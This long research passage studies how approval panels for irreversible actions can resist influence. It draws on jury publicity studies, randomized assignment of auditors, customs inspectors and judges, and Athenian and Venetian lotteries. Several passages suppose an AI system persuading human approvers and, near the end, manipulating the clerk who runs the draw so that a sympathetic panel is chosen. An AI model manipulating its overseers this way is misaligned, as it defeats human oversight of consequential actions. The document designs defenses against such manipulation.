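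According to Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, Bruschke argues that researchers have massively overstated publicity's effect on juries, partly because experiments leave little time between the publicity and the verdict. *Examining Pretrial Publicity in a Shadow Jury Paradigm* (2014) addresses some of this criticism. It used a real trial and compared 115 local residents, who had seen the actual coverage, with 156 people who had seen coverage the researchers showed them. Both the slant and the amount of publicity affected judgments.

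If approvers behave like jurors, prior influence will have little effect when the file clearly supports approval or refusal, and the most effect when either decision would be reasonable. An attacker who can choose the request would therefore choose one that could reasonably be decided either way.

### From *Irvin* to *Tsarnaev*

The US Constitution guarantees criminal defendants an impartial jury. In *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that publicity had denied one to a man accused of six murders around Evansville, Indiana, and overturned his conviction. The local court had moved his trial only to the adjoining county, where people read the same newspapers. By the Supreme Court's account, the trial judge removed 268 of 430 prospective jurors because they had fixed opinions about his guilt. Eight of the twelve who served thought he was guilty, though each said they could be impartial.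 The Supreme Court also held that jurors may know about a case and have opinions on it, if they can set those opinions aside.

In *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966), the Supreme Court also overturned an Ohio jury's conviction of Sam Sheppard, a doctor, for murdering his wife. Reporters had crowded the courtroom, and newspapers had printed the jurors' names and addresses. The Court said the trial judge should have done more to control the publicity. In a later case, it described the Irvin and Sheppard trials as having an atmosphere "utterly corrupted by press coverage".

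Later decisions gave trial judges more freedom. In *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991), the Court held that a judge did not have to ask jurors what they had read, at least on the facts of that case. *Skilling v. United States* (2010) concerned Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of Enron, an energy company whose collapse had hurt many people in Houston. The trial judge kept the case there because he thought the coverage had been mostly objective and questioning would identify biased jurors. Prospective jurors answered 77 questions on a 14-page form. The Supreme Court upheld the decision, noting that Houston was large, that four years had passed since Enron's bankruptcy and that the jury had acquitted Skilling on nine counts.

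In *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2022), the Supreme Court reinstated the death sentence of Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, who was tried in Boston for the 2013 bombing of the city's marathon. The trial judge had summoned 1,373 people, given them a form with 100 questions and spent three weeks questioning the 256 who remained. An appeals court had overturned the sentence partly because he declined to ask every one of them what they had learned from the media.

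This approach relies heavily on jurors' own assurances and on the judge's ability to assess them. In *Presumed Guilty*, Moretto (2020) calls the courts' reliance on traditional voir dire misplaced. In *Twitter Taint*, Kistler (2024) argues that defendants should sometimes have a right to ask individual jurors what they have seen, particularly when nationwide coverage has made a change of venue less useful.

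### Whether questioning finds biased jurors

In *On the Effectiveness of Voir Dire in Criminal Cases*, Kerr, Kramer and colleagues (1991) tested whether experienced judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers could identify the biased members of a jury pool when nearly everyone had seen the publicity. They asked the professionals which mock jurors they would remove, then compared those jurors' verdicts with those of the jurors the professionals would have kept.

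The jurors who would have been removed were no more biased than the rest. Jurors who admitted they might find it hard to disregard the publicity were no more likely to convict than those who did not admit this. After all the removals, the remaining jurors' verdicts still differed from those of people who had never seen the coverage.

Suppose 60 percent of a large pool is biased. If questioning removes half of the pool without regard to bias, 60 percent of the rest are still biased, and all three members of a three-person panel will be biased 22 percent of the time. If questioning removed 80 percent of the biased people and 20 percent of the others, the biased share would fall to 27 percent, and all three members would be biased 2 percent of the time. Kerr and colleagues found something much closer to the first result, so a long and careful selection process may make an agency more confident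 in its panels without making them safer.

One reason may be the wording of the questions. The Jury Expert's *Part I* (2015) reports that judges and lawyers often ask leading questions, such as whether a person can keep an open mind, before prospective jurors can explore their biases. People learn that a good citizen answers yes. Courts question jurors more carefully in prominent cases. Hannaford-Agor (2008), in *When all eyes are watching*, analyzed a survey of nearly 12,000 American jury trials, including 718 that the judges or lawyers involved had described as notorious.

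| | Notorious trials | Routine trials |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors questioned individually in private | 46% | 30% |
| Questionnaire written for the case | 23% | 5% |
| Average length of questioning, non-capital felonies | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Jurors showed symptoms of stress | 21% | 5% |

Private questions and questionnaires make people more willing to disclose what they know, but they are less useful if people do not know how the coverage has affected them. *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* concludes that many jurors believe they can ignore what they have read, and many judges believe they can correct its influence, but both are usually wrong. Asking approvers about outside influence would likewise miss a persuaded officer who sincerely promises to judge a request on its merits.

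### Instructions and delay

Telling jurors to ignore publicity does not reliably help either. *Pretrial Publicity, Judicial Remedies, and Jury Bias* (Kramer, Kerr and Carroll, 1990) found the standard instruction ineffective. *Pretrial publicity and civil cases* (Bornstein, Whisenhunt and colleagues, 2002) found that a judge's warning in a civil case did not reduce the bias that publicity had created. People who heard the warning both before and after the evidence viewed the defendant as less culpable, but this happened whether or not they had been exposed to the publicity, so the gap between the two groups remained.

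Education about bias has not worked any better. In *Trial by Tabloid*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2022) showed mock jurors a video about implicit bias, which is bias that people may not notice in themselves. The video did not reduce the effect of publicity.

Jurors may be better at disregarding information when they have a specific reason to distrust it. Kassin and Sommers (1997) let mock jurors hear a recorded confession and then told them to disregard it. Those who learned that the police had obtained it illegally still used it, but those who learned that the recording was barely audible mostly ignored it, presumably because a barely audible recording is poor evidence, while an illegally obtained confession may still be true. An agency that discovers a misleading message should therefore tell approvers exactly what is false in it, which would probably help more than a general reminder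 to be impartial.

Kramer and colleagues found that delaying the trial reduced the effect of factual publicity, which contained incriminating information, but not of emotional publicity, which aroused feelings against the defendant without directly incriminating him. Steblay and colleagues found larger effects in studies with longer gaps between the publicity and the verdict, possibly because people remember a claim after they have forgotten where it came from. But the studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that waiting makes the bias worse.

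The persuasive effect of AI conversations in Hackenburg's experiments faded over five to ten months, but those conversations mostly used factual claims. A waiting period might be less effective against an appeal that made an approver angry at a colleague or fond of the system making the request.

### Exposed and unexposed jurors on one panel

Courts often assume that jurors who have seen no publicity will correct those who have. *Keep your Bias to Yourself* (Ruva and Guenther, 2017) tested this with 648 students on 126 mock juries. Each student first read news coverage that was hostile to a woman accused of murdering her husband, hostile to the dead husband, or unrelated to the case. About a week later, the students watched the trial and deliberated in groups of four to six. Everyone on a "pure" jury had read the same kind of coverage, while "mixed" juries were split about evenly between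 two kinds.

CONCEPT Professional Training's *Keep Your Bias to Yourself* reports that before deliberating, 68 percent of the jurors who had read coverage hostile to the defendant voted guilty, while 74 percent of those who had read coverage hostile to the victim voted not guilty. Talking to people with the same exposure did not moderate these views. On juries where everyone had read coverage hostile to the victim, the share voting not guilty rose to 84 percent after deliberation.

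Mixing jurors helped when they had different biases. Jurors who had read coverage hostile to the victim voted not guilty only 64 percent of the time after deliberating on mixed juries. Ruva and Guenther conclude that juries can reach less biased decisions when their members have seen differently slanted coverage than when all have seen the same slant.

Juries that mixed jurors who had read coverage hostile to the defendant with jurors who had not judged her about as harshly as juries on which everyone had read it. After deliberating, the uninformed jurors on these mixed juries were more inclined to think her guilty than uninformed jurors who had deliberated only among themselves. The experiment could not show exactly how the bias spread. Exposed jurors may have offered more arguments for their side, or the others may have gone along with them.

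After deliberating, exposed jurors still interpreted ambiguous testimony in line with the publicity, and those who had read coverage hostile to the defendant still mistook some of it for trial evidence. A more balanced verdict from a mixed jury therefore did not necessarily mean that its members had come to understand the case better.

Later studies support parts of this account. Ruva and Coy (2020) ran a similar experiment with 495 mock jurors on 96 juries. The University of South Florida reports that uninformed jurors voted not guilty 81 percent of the time after deliberating with people who had read coverage hostile to the prosecution, and guilty 38 percent of the time when the coverage was hostile to the defense. Ruva, Diaz Ortega and O'Grady (2022), in *What Drives a Jury's Deliberation?*, studied the discussions of 63 juries and found that the mix of jurors affected how members slanted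 the evidence.

In *The influence of heterogeneous exposure and pre-deliberation queries on pretrial publicity effects* (2016), Bruschke, Gonis and colleagues found that positive publicity affected conviction rates but negative publicity did not. They suggest that differences in exposure within a jury help explain why earlier studies disagreed. The evidence that bias passes to uninformed jurors is therefore suggestive, and comes largely from one research group's work with mock juries.

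An agency could keep biased officers from swaying an uninfluenced one by counting refusals before the panel talks. An officer who has heard the opposing case may also be a better safeguard than one who has heard nothing and so has no ready answer to a colleague's confident account.

### Moving the Oklahoma City trial to Denver

Kramer and colleagues judged a change of venue, or bringing in jurors from elsewhere, the most effective remedy and the most expensive. Courts seldom use it. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it* summarizes a study that found newspaper coverage of capital cases highly negative and sensational, and notes that judges rarely move these trials.

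The best-known change of venue followed the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. Judge Richard Matsch found that prejudice against Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols was too strong for a fair trial anywhere in Oklahoma, and moved the case to Denver. But television coverage had been intense throughout the country, as *Publicity in Criminal Cases* notes, and people in Denver had also seen the ruined building and the arrests.

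Moving the trial to Denver could provide jurors who were less connected to the crime. Many people in Oklahoma knew victims, rescuers or their families, and local news followed the survivors for months. If emotional publicity affects jurors for longer than factual publicity does, Denver's distance from the bombing may have mattered more than any difference in what people knew.

The verdicts are some evidence that Denver jurors could still weigh the charges separately. One jury convicted McVeigh of murder and sentenced him to death. Another convicted Nichols of conspiracy and involuntary manslaughter but acquitted him of murder. In 2004 an Oklahoma state jury convicted Nichols of 161 murders. The location may not explain the different outcome, because the state trial also involved different laws and prosecutors.

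Social media further weakens the link between where people live and what coverage they have seen. Tenzer (2023) criticizes lower courts for ignoring social media when deciding whether to move a trial. Courts that consider it may find few places the coverage has not reached.

An agency that suspects its officers have been influenced could similarly send a request to approvers in another city or institution. This would help if the influence came from local loyalties, a regional newspaper or the agency's own briefings. It would do little if approvers in both places used the same AI assistant, unless the persuasion depended on facts or relationships that mattered only at the first agency. As with the adjoining county in Irvin's case, people in a different place can still have the same sources.

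### Isolating the jury

When a court fully sequesters a jury, the jurors stay in a hotel. Court officers escort them to and from the courtroom, remove news about the case from what they read and watch, and supervise their calls and visits. This protects jurors from outside influence during the trial but cannot undo what they learned before jury selection.

Isolation is also reliable only when it is complete. In Sheppard's case, the court sequestered the jurors during their deliberations but let them telephone home without proper supervision. A phone with access to an AI chatbot would weaken isolation much more, because a juror could ask it for an opinion on the evidence as well as for news.

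Isolating a jury can have serious drawbacks. The jury in O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial spent almost nine months in isolation. The judge dismissed ten jurors, leaving only two alternates, and some jurors protested when he replaced several of their guards. Long isolation also excludes people who cannot leave children, patients or businesses, which narrows the range of people on the jury. It also leaves jurors with little company except one another, which could make it easier for one person's bias to spread.

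Judges seldom sequester, or isolate, a jury for an entire trial, but good figures are hard to find. In Hannaford-Agor's survey, judges sequestered jurors in 24.5 percent of notorious trials and 24.3 percent of routine ones, but these figures probably include many juries kept together only during deliberations. The similar rates do suggest that publicity has little influence on the decision to sequester. Researchers also have little direct evidence that isolation produces fairer verdicts, because they could hardly keep volunteers in a hotel for weeks, and judges do not choose at random which real juries to isolate.

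Approvers need much less time than jurors, so a short sequestration is practical. Three officers drawn that morning could spend the afternoon in a room with the original records, leaving their phones and AI assistants outside.

### Measuring bias that people cannot report

Before a change of venue, lawyers can survey people in two communities and compare their answers, which gives courts further evidence that does not depend on people recognizing their own bias. Nietzel and Dillehay (1983) described surveys in which residents of the county where the trial was due were more likely than people elsewhere to know about the case and to think the defendant guilty. Such a comparison can show that publicity has shifted opinion across a whole jury pool, though not which individuals are biased.

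An agency could do the same by giving a sample request to its own officers and to qualified outsiders, such as retired officers or staff at a similar agency. If the officers approved it much more often than the outsiders did, the agency could send the real request to an outside panel without having to decide whether any particular officer was telling the truth about being impartial.

The comparison needs more people than many agencies have. An agency would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 58 and 42 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. A difference between 66 and 34 percent would require about 35 in each group. A pool of 60 officers could therefore reveal a strong influence but would often miss one as large as the average effect of publicity after a trial. Repeating the test with several requests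 would help, as long as the officers did not recognize them as tests. If the same influence had reached the outsiders, both groups would give similar answers and the comparison would not detect it.

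## Field studies of random assignment among auditors, customs inspectors and judges

Unlike jurors, who usually decide one case, auditors, inspectors and judges may deal with the same companies and lawyers for years. Some governments assign these officials at random so that the people they oversee cannot choose them. Researchers have measured the effects on real pollution reports, import taxes and lawsuits. In most of these settings one official decides alone, so the studies provide evidence about the effect of who decides but little evidence about how a panel would behave.

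### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Properly auditing a textile factory, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped measurements and made up the results.

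The old system already required some rotation, since an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Auditors still filed dishonest reports, probably because the next firm also depended on factories for work.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 factories in two industrial regions, and about half of them kept the old system. The other half had new rules:

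- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 percent of readings were above the limit, while the independent engineers found that 59 percent were. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories,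 which faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence for the reforms as a package but only weak evidence for random assignment alone, because every factory under the new rules got all of the reforms. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and the parts also depended on one another. Without the repeat readings, a factory could still have paid its randomly chosen auditor on the side, and auditors known to be lenient would still have won more work if assignment had not been random. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not vary them experimentally.

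The regulator later adopted only part of the experiment's design. Random assignment and fixed fees began in January 2015, but on-site rechecking had still not started in 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funded the experiment. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had taken up only the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later.

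### Municipal auditors in Italy

A reform in Italy comes closer to testing random assignment by itself. Until 2011, Italian mayors chose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets. The government then switched to a random draw as part of a larger austerity package. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains that the rest of the package took effect everywhere at once, while each town switched to the draw only when its sitting auditor's term ended. Researchers could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that had not.

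Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used this difference in timing. The draw broke the connections between auditors and mayors, and the towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments showed lasting improvements. The gains were largest where mayors were most likely to have captured their auditors. They were also larger when auditors had more expertise, so an agency that widened its pool to include less qualified people might lose some of the benefit.

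Even this study does not separate the effect of the lottery from the effect of ending the mayors' power to choose their auditors. An independent office that picked auditors by judgment might have achieved some of the same improvement.

### Customs inspectors in Madagascar

At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, customs software was supposed to send each import declaration to whichever inspector on duty had the fewest declarations waiting. Fast inspectors would therefore receive more than slow ones, but nobody filing a declaration could choose the inspector. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption in Customs*, tested whether the assignments followed this rule. They describe their method in detail in a 2021 working paper of the same name.

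The researchers looked for inspectors who handled too many declarations from the same broker, an agent who files declarations for importers. If assignment is random, an inspector who handles 6 percent of all declarations in a half-year should handle about 6 percent of each broker's, or about ten of the 173 that a typical broker filed. The researchers simulated the random assignment thousands of times, allowing for uncertainty about how fast each inspector worked. They flagged an inspector and a broker only if the two were paired more often than in 99 percent of the simulated draws, and only if this held for at least 99 percent of the working speeds they tried.

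Flagged pairs handled 10.3 percent of declarations between January 2015 and November 2017. These declarations carried higher tax rates and lower stated prices than others, both warning signs of tax evasion. Yet the inspectors cleared them faster and reported fraud less often. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for the inspectors' workloads and how often each pair had dealt with each other before.

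Chalendard and colleagues conclude that brokers probably paid the customs IT staff or the port manager to assign a particular inspector, and shared the tax savings with that inspector, though the researchers did not observe any bribes. They put the lost tax revenue at about 3 percent of total taxes collected, most of it due to a few inspectors and brokers. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55 percent of the loss.

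Ordinary performance figures would not have exposed these inspectors. They had obtained the most valuable declarations, so they collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues even though they left much of the tax due uncollected. New inspectors handled fewer suspicious declarations than established ones, which fits the laboratory evidence that bribery depends on long relationships.

After seeing the preliminary results, the head of customs took assignment away from the IT department. On November 18, 2017, GasyNet, an outside company that already analyzed risks for customs, began running the lottery on its own software, and suspicious pairings almost disappeared.

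They returned about four months later. Customs IT staff had found a way to switch off the automatic messages sent to GasyNet about new declarations. Declarations filed while the messages were off never entered GasyNet's lottery, and many went to inspectors the same brokers had favored before. In all, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, about 7 percent, bypassed the lottery this way. GasyNet identified them by comparing its daily list with customs' list of cleared declarations.

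Suspicious pairings stayed rare among the declarations that GasyNet did assign, so the lottery itself had worked and the attackers had bypassed it. They also seem to have used the new method on especially valuable shipments. Chalendard and colleagues roughly estimate that honest treatment would have raised the tax by 26 percent on suspicious declarations before the reform, and by 130 percent on those that later bypassed GasyNet and reached a favored inspector.

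### Patent cases in West Texas

People can also seek out a favorable official without bribing anyone. In judge shopping, someone files a lawsuit in a particular place to get a particular judge. In 2018 Alan Albright, a former patent lawyer, became the only federal district judge in Waco, in the Western District of Texas. Patent owners who filed there were almost certain to get him, and by 2021 a quarter of all American patent cases were in Waco. Lawyers thought his procedures favored patent owners, partly because early trial dates made it harder for defendants to challenge a patent at the US patent office.

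On July 25, 2022, the district's chief judge ordered that new Waco patent cases be assigned at random to any of its twelve judges. In *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (2024), Ganglmair, Helmers and Love compared filings before and after the order with filings in other federal districts. Judge Albright's share of the new cases fell from 100 percent to an average of 11 percent. New cases fell by 71 percent, from 76 a month to 22. Most patent owners who had been filing in the district stopped.

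A one-in-nine chance of getting the preferred judge was therefore too small to attract most of them. This suggests that even moderate randomness can discourage people when each attempt is expensive and they can go elsewhere.

The order also made an exception for related cases, which could still go to a judge who already had one of them. Ganglmair and colleagues left such cases out of their count. The exception saves time because the judge already knows the facts. An approval office with a similar rule would give requesters a reason to present a new request as the continuation of one that a friendly panel had approved.

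### Bankruptcy lotteries that lawyers can predict

An American company that cannot pay its debts may file for reorganization under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code. The judge can convert the case to a Chapter 7 liquidation, in which the company's assets are sold. Creditors with collateral may prefer liquidation, while unsecured creditors generally recover more from reorganization, so both care which judge they get. In an earlier survey of all the bankruptcy courts, only one reported assigning judges non-randomly.

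Hüther and Kleiner's *Are Judges Randomly Assigned to Chapter 11 Bankruptcies?* examined company filings from 2010 to 2020 and found that hedge funds' investments predicted which judge a case would get. Funds that held unsecured debt were less likely than funds with secured debt to get a judge who often converted cases to liquidation. The funds had invested before the court assigned a judge, so they could not have been reacting to the assignment. The effect was strongest when a fund had a seat on the company's board, where it could influence the date of filing. It also appeared in districts that stated that they assigned judges at random.

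According to the Kelley School of Business, where Kleiner teaches, courts try to balance their judges' workloads, so a judge who has just received a large case is less likely to receive the next one. Investors who follow recent cases can estimate whose turn is coming and time their filing accordingly. The assignment of small cases, which barely affect workloads, did seem to be largely random. Hüther and Kleiner recommend either a truly random draw or more judges. They acknowledge that a truly random draw may give one judge several large cases in a short time.

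An approval office could make the same mistake by sharing out the work too evenly. Suppose it has twelve officers, draws panels of three, and lets nobody serve twice until everyone has served once. After three requests, nine officers have served and the other three must form the next panel, so an attacker who has tracked the earlier panels knows who they are before submitting anything.

*Manipulating Random Assignment*, a study of personal bankruptcies, found similar timing in Chapter 7 cases, in which a trustee, typically a private lawyer, examines the debtor's finances and sells any available assets. It found that in Chicago and parts of New York, trustees at the same court had substantially different kinds of cases, which a working lottery would have prevented. Cases filed without a lawyer showed no such imbalance. A broken lottery would have affected everyone, so this points to lawyers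 who timed their filings to get or avoid certain trustees. The problem was smaller in Los Angeles, which had a different assignment procedure.

### Testing Brazil's Supreme Court

Brazil's Supreme Court assigns each case in its lottery to one justice, who can decide some cases alone and otherwise writes the report that the other justices vote on. The court says its software chooses the justice at random, taking account of caseloads, past assignments and related cases, but it keeps the program secret. Public interest in the lottery grew when the court began hearing cases from Car Wash, a large corruption investigation.

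Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2019), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, analyzed more than 600,000 cases that the court had assigned between 2008 and 2017. With equal chances, each of the court's 11 seats would receive about 9 percent of the cases over the long run. The researchers rejected the hypothesis of equal chances for all 14 main types of case, and for 13 of them after allowing for earlier assignments. With so many cases, even a small difference is statistically significant. The estimated chances were mostly below 15 percent, and the researchers saw no strong evidence of a large bias.

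They also did not know how busy each justice was or which cases had skipped the lottery because they were related to earlier ones. Either factor could have produced unequal shares without any tampering. Marcondes and colleagues conclude that statistical tests of past assignments cannot settle whether a lottery is fair, let alone whether a particular case was assigned fairly.

The customs test was more informative partly because it checked whether particular inspectors received too many declarations from particular brokers. Inspectors in Toamasina also received unequal numbers of declarations, for the legitimate reason that some worked faster. But a fast inspector should get more declarations from every broker, so a large excess from only one broker is suspicious. An approval office should likewise check whether certain requesters keep getting certain officers, not only whether every officer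 serves equally often.

### Protecting the draw

When a lottery stops people from choosing their official, they have a reason to undermine the lottery. People in Madagascar did this by switching off the lottery's input, while those in American bankruptcy courts learned to predict the results. An agency that chooses its approvers by lot therefore has to protect the draw as carefully as it protects the approvers.

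One safeguard is to let outsiders check each draw. Marcondes and colleagues recommend open-source programs and complete auditability. They cite a principle of cryptography from 1883, that a system should stay secure even if an enemy learns how it works. An office could follow this principle and still keep the panel's names secret until the panel has decided:

1. The office fixes its list of eligible officers and publishes the program that will draw the names.
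2. It chooses a secret number and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint does not reveal the number, but would expose any later change to it. The office does the same for the list of officers if their names are confidential.
3. After the requester has submitted a final text, the program combines the secret number with a public one that nobody could have predicted, such as the result of that evening's state lottery. The combined number determines the panel.
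4. Once the panel has decided, the office reveals the secret number and gives auditors the list, so that they can repeat the draw.

A dishonest clerk could still leak the names but could not choose them. None of these studies measured whether public randomness reduces tampering, so the argument for it is theoretical.

There is better evidence for logging overrides. The port manager in Toamasina could reassign a declaration if an inspector was absent, and did so for 6 percent of declarations. Reassignment was much more likely when the lottery had picked someone other than the broker's usual inspectors. The researchers found this because customs had recorded every reassignment. Customs had not recorded when each inspector was logged in, so the researchers could not check each original assignment against the rule. An approval office should log both reassignments and login times, and should replace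 an absent officer by drawing another name instead of letting a manager choose.

Having an outside operator, GasyNet, run the draw also helped in Madagascar, but GasyNet could randomize only the declarations it received. Comparing the two lists exposed the bypass after customs had cleared the goods, which would be too late for an irreversible action. The system that carries out the action should therefore refuse any request without the outside operator's signed record of the draw. Customs did not go this far in the study, although better IT infrastructure eventually helped end the manipulation there.

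Routine statistical tests work best when there are many decisions. Customs had thousands of declarations a year, while an office that approves irreversible actions may have a few dozen. Suppose one administrator makes 20 requests in a year, and the office draws three of its 60 officers for each. Officers would serve on one panel each on average, but about one of the 60 would be expected to serve on four or more by chance. A clerk who steered four requests to a friend would therefore not stand out. An attacker who needs only one rigged panel would leave no statistical pattern. A small office should therefore verify every draw and use statistics only as a supplement.

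### Attackers who can use any approver

The people in these studies who tried to influence assignments needed a particular official. A broker had to reach the inspector who had agreed to cooperate, and a patent owner wanted Judge Albright. An attacker who has persuaded nearly the whole pool has no reason to tamper with the lottery, because almost any official it selects will already be persuaded.

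Protecting the draw matters more when an attacker has persuaded only part of the pool. If 15 of 60 officers are persuaded, the chance that a randomly drawn panel of three will unanimously approve the attacker's request is 1.3 percent. Controlling the draw raises it to 100 percent. The attacker might also gain that control by persuasion. An AI system that had failed to persuade most of the officers could try to convince the one clerk who runs the lottery that a request is urgent and that an unavailable officer needs replacing.

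The Texas case is closer to persuasion than the customs case, because the patent owners were looking for a judge whose usual practices already suited them. An AI system that talks to every officer in a pool could similarly learn which ones are already sympathetic to a request, but random assignment would keep it from choosing one of them to decide.

The repeat readings in Gujarat may apply to persuasion better than the lottery does. The engineers compared each report with a physical measurement, which would expose an auditor who sincerely believed a factory was clean as readily as one who had taken a bribe. An agency could have someone outside the pool check the factual claims in a request before anyone carries it out, such as whether a second copy of the archive exists. The check would fail if the same source had misled the checker, and it would not help with an officer who already knew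 the facts.

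## Historical and modern records of bodies chosen by lot

Governments tried to keep bribers away from panels chosen by lot more than two thousand years before customs offices used software for the same purpose. The most detailed early account is the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a fourth-century BC work that scholars attribute to Aristotle or his pupils.

### A day in the Athenian courts

Athens drew a pool of 6,000 jurors by lot each year, as Owen and Smith (2018) explain in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*. A jury usually had about 500 members, though important cases went to 1,000 or 1,500. Jurors heard both sides, voted by majority without discussing the case, and went home the same day.

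According to the *Constitution*, bribery of juries began some time after the statesman Pericles introduced pay for jurors. It names Anytus, a general on trial for losing the fortress of Pylos, as the first person to escape conviction this way. By the time of the *Constitution*, the courts had a long procedure for the day of a trial:

1. Jurors arrived at a separate entrance for each of the city's ten tribes and dropped wooden tickets with their names into chests. An official drew one ticket from each chest, and its owner hung up the rest for the main draw. A permanent ticket-hanger might have tampered with the results.
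2. The official then drew black and white dice, and each white one selected five jurors. A briber could not know before that morning who would serve.
3. Each selected juror drew a counter marked with the letter of a court. The official put the juror's ticket in that court's chest, so that jurors could not choose their court and nobody could fill a court with friends.
4. Jurors carried a staff in their court's color, which exposed anyone who went into a different one.
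5. Another draw matched presiding magistrates to courts, so no magistrate knew in advance which court he would have.
6. The magistrate drew five jurors from different tribes, one to run the water clock that timed the speeches and four to count the votes. Nobody could corrupt them beforehand.
7. Each juror received two bronze ballots, one with a hollow stem and one with a solid stem, in full view of both sides. This prevented anyone from getting two of the same kind. Jurors covered the stems with their fingers as they voted, so the two sides could not see which ballot counted.
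8. Jurors received the token for their pay only when they voted, which discouraged abstention.

The secret ballot hindered vote buying, and the pay token made it harder to bribe opponents not to vote, at least after they had arrived in court.

The jury's size made it hard to buy outright. If a briber had paid 2,400 of the 6,000 jurors and everyone else voted the other way, the chance of a bribed majority on a jury of 501 would have been about one in a million. But if the honest jurors were evenly divided, bribing only 600 would have won about 99 percent of the time. A rumor that raised every juror's chance of voting one way from 50 to 55 percent would have worked equally well, if the jurors judged independently. A large jury that decides by majority is therefore a poor defense against mass persuasion, even when nobody can predict or identify its members.

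### Athenian responses to persuasive speakers

The Athenians also worried about persuasion, mainly in the Assembly, where any citizen could speak. The *Constitution* describes how speakers stirred up anger against ten generals after the sea battle of Arginusae in 406 BC. The people condemned all ten in a single decision, although by this account some had not fought in the battle.

A few years later the Assembly lost its power to pass laws by itself. It could still start the process, but a panel of 1,001 citizens chosen by lot had to approve each new law. *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (Bouricius, 2013) cites the historian Mogens Hansen's view that this second review gave people time to recover from a skilled speaker's influence. An approval office could copy this by having a new panel confirm an irreversible decision some days later. The delay would help if the first panel had heard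 a stirring speech, but not if both panels relied on the same misleading records.

These sources show what the Athenians feared, but not how much bribery their procedures prevented. The *Constitution* gives no count of bribed juries before or after any reform, and its elaborate rules might reflect either success or a persistent problem. It does link one change to an actual abuse. Athens had once divided certain offices among its demes, the villages and neighborhoods that made up each tribe, but the demes sold the posts, so the city began filling most of them from the whole tribe. This is evidence that small pools were easier to corrupt, although the *Constitution* does not record whether the larger ones stayed honest.

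### Ten rounds to choose a Doge

From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, Venice used lots to choose the people who would elect its head of state, the Doge. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) analyze the procedure as a security protocol in *Electing the Doge of Venice*. The electorate was the Great Council, which had 480 eligible members in 1268. No two people from the same family could sit in the same electoral group.

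| Round | People chosen | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Lot |
| 2 | 9 | Lot |
| 3 | 40 | Vote, with 7 of 9 approving each person |
| 4 | 12 | Lot |
| 5 | 25 | Vote, 9 of 12 |
| 6 | 9 | Lot |
| 7 | 45 | Vote, 7 of 9 |
| 8 | 11 | Lot |
| 9 | 41 | Vote, 9 of 11 |
| 10 | The Doge | Vote, 25 of 41 |

The lots kept anyone from predicting who would sit in the final group and bribing them in advance. They also gave a minority some chance of winning, because a lucky draw could give it control of a small group.

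The supermajority rules gave minorities a veto. Three of nine electors could block a list, so the larger faction had to negotiate with them. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that a faction with 138 of the 480 voters, or 29 percent, had a better than even chance of holding a veto at some stage. A three-quarters threshold also prevented two or three smaller factions from combining to outvote the largest one.

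To measure resistance to corruption, Mowbray and Gollmann assume that the attacker has corrupted a share of a large electorate and that everyone else supports a single rival. Their formula gives these chances of success:

| Share of voters corrupted | Simple majority vote | Venetian procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 7% |
| 30% | 0% | 19% |
| 40% | 0% | 33% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% |
| 70% | 100% | 81% |
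| 80% | 100% | 93% |

The Venetian procedure made an attacker who controlled most of the voters less certain to win, but it gave an attacker who controlled few of them a chance they would not have had under a majority vote. That may be a reasonable tradeoff when a city must have a ruler, but an approval panel can refuse. If an attacker had persuaded 70 percent of a large pool, nine approvers drawn by lot would all approve only 4 percent of the time. With 20 percent persuaded, they would all approve about once in two million draws.

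The ten rounds were also more complicated than necessary. Mowbray and Gollmann devised a seven-round version that gives almost identical results. They suspect that the long ritual was partly "security theatre", which showed the nobles that their colleagues took the election seriously and would accept the winner. Repeating a draw in this way would do little to protect an agency from attackers.

### Attacks that the Venetian lots left open

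Mowbray and Gollmann think the easiest way to rig the election was through the person who drew the lots. This was at first a noble and, from 1328, the first boy a certain official saw after praying at St Mark's Basilica on election day. Because everyone knew the place and time, a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and sent him there at the right moment, though Mowbray and Gollmann do not report that anyone did.

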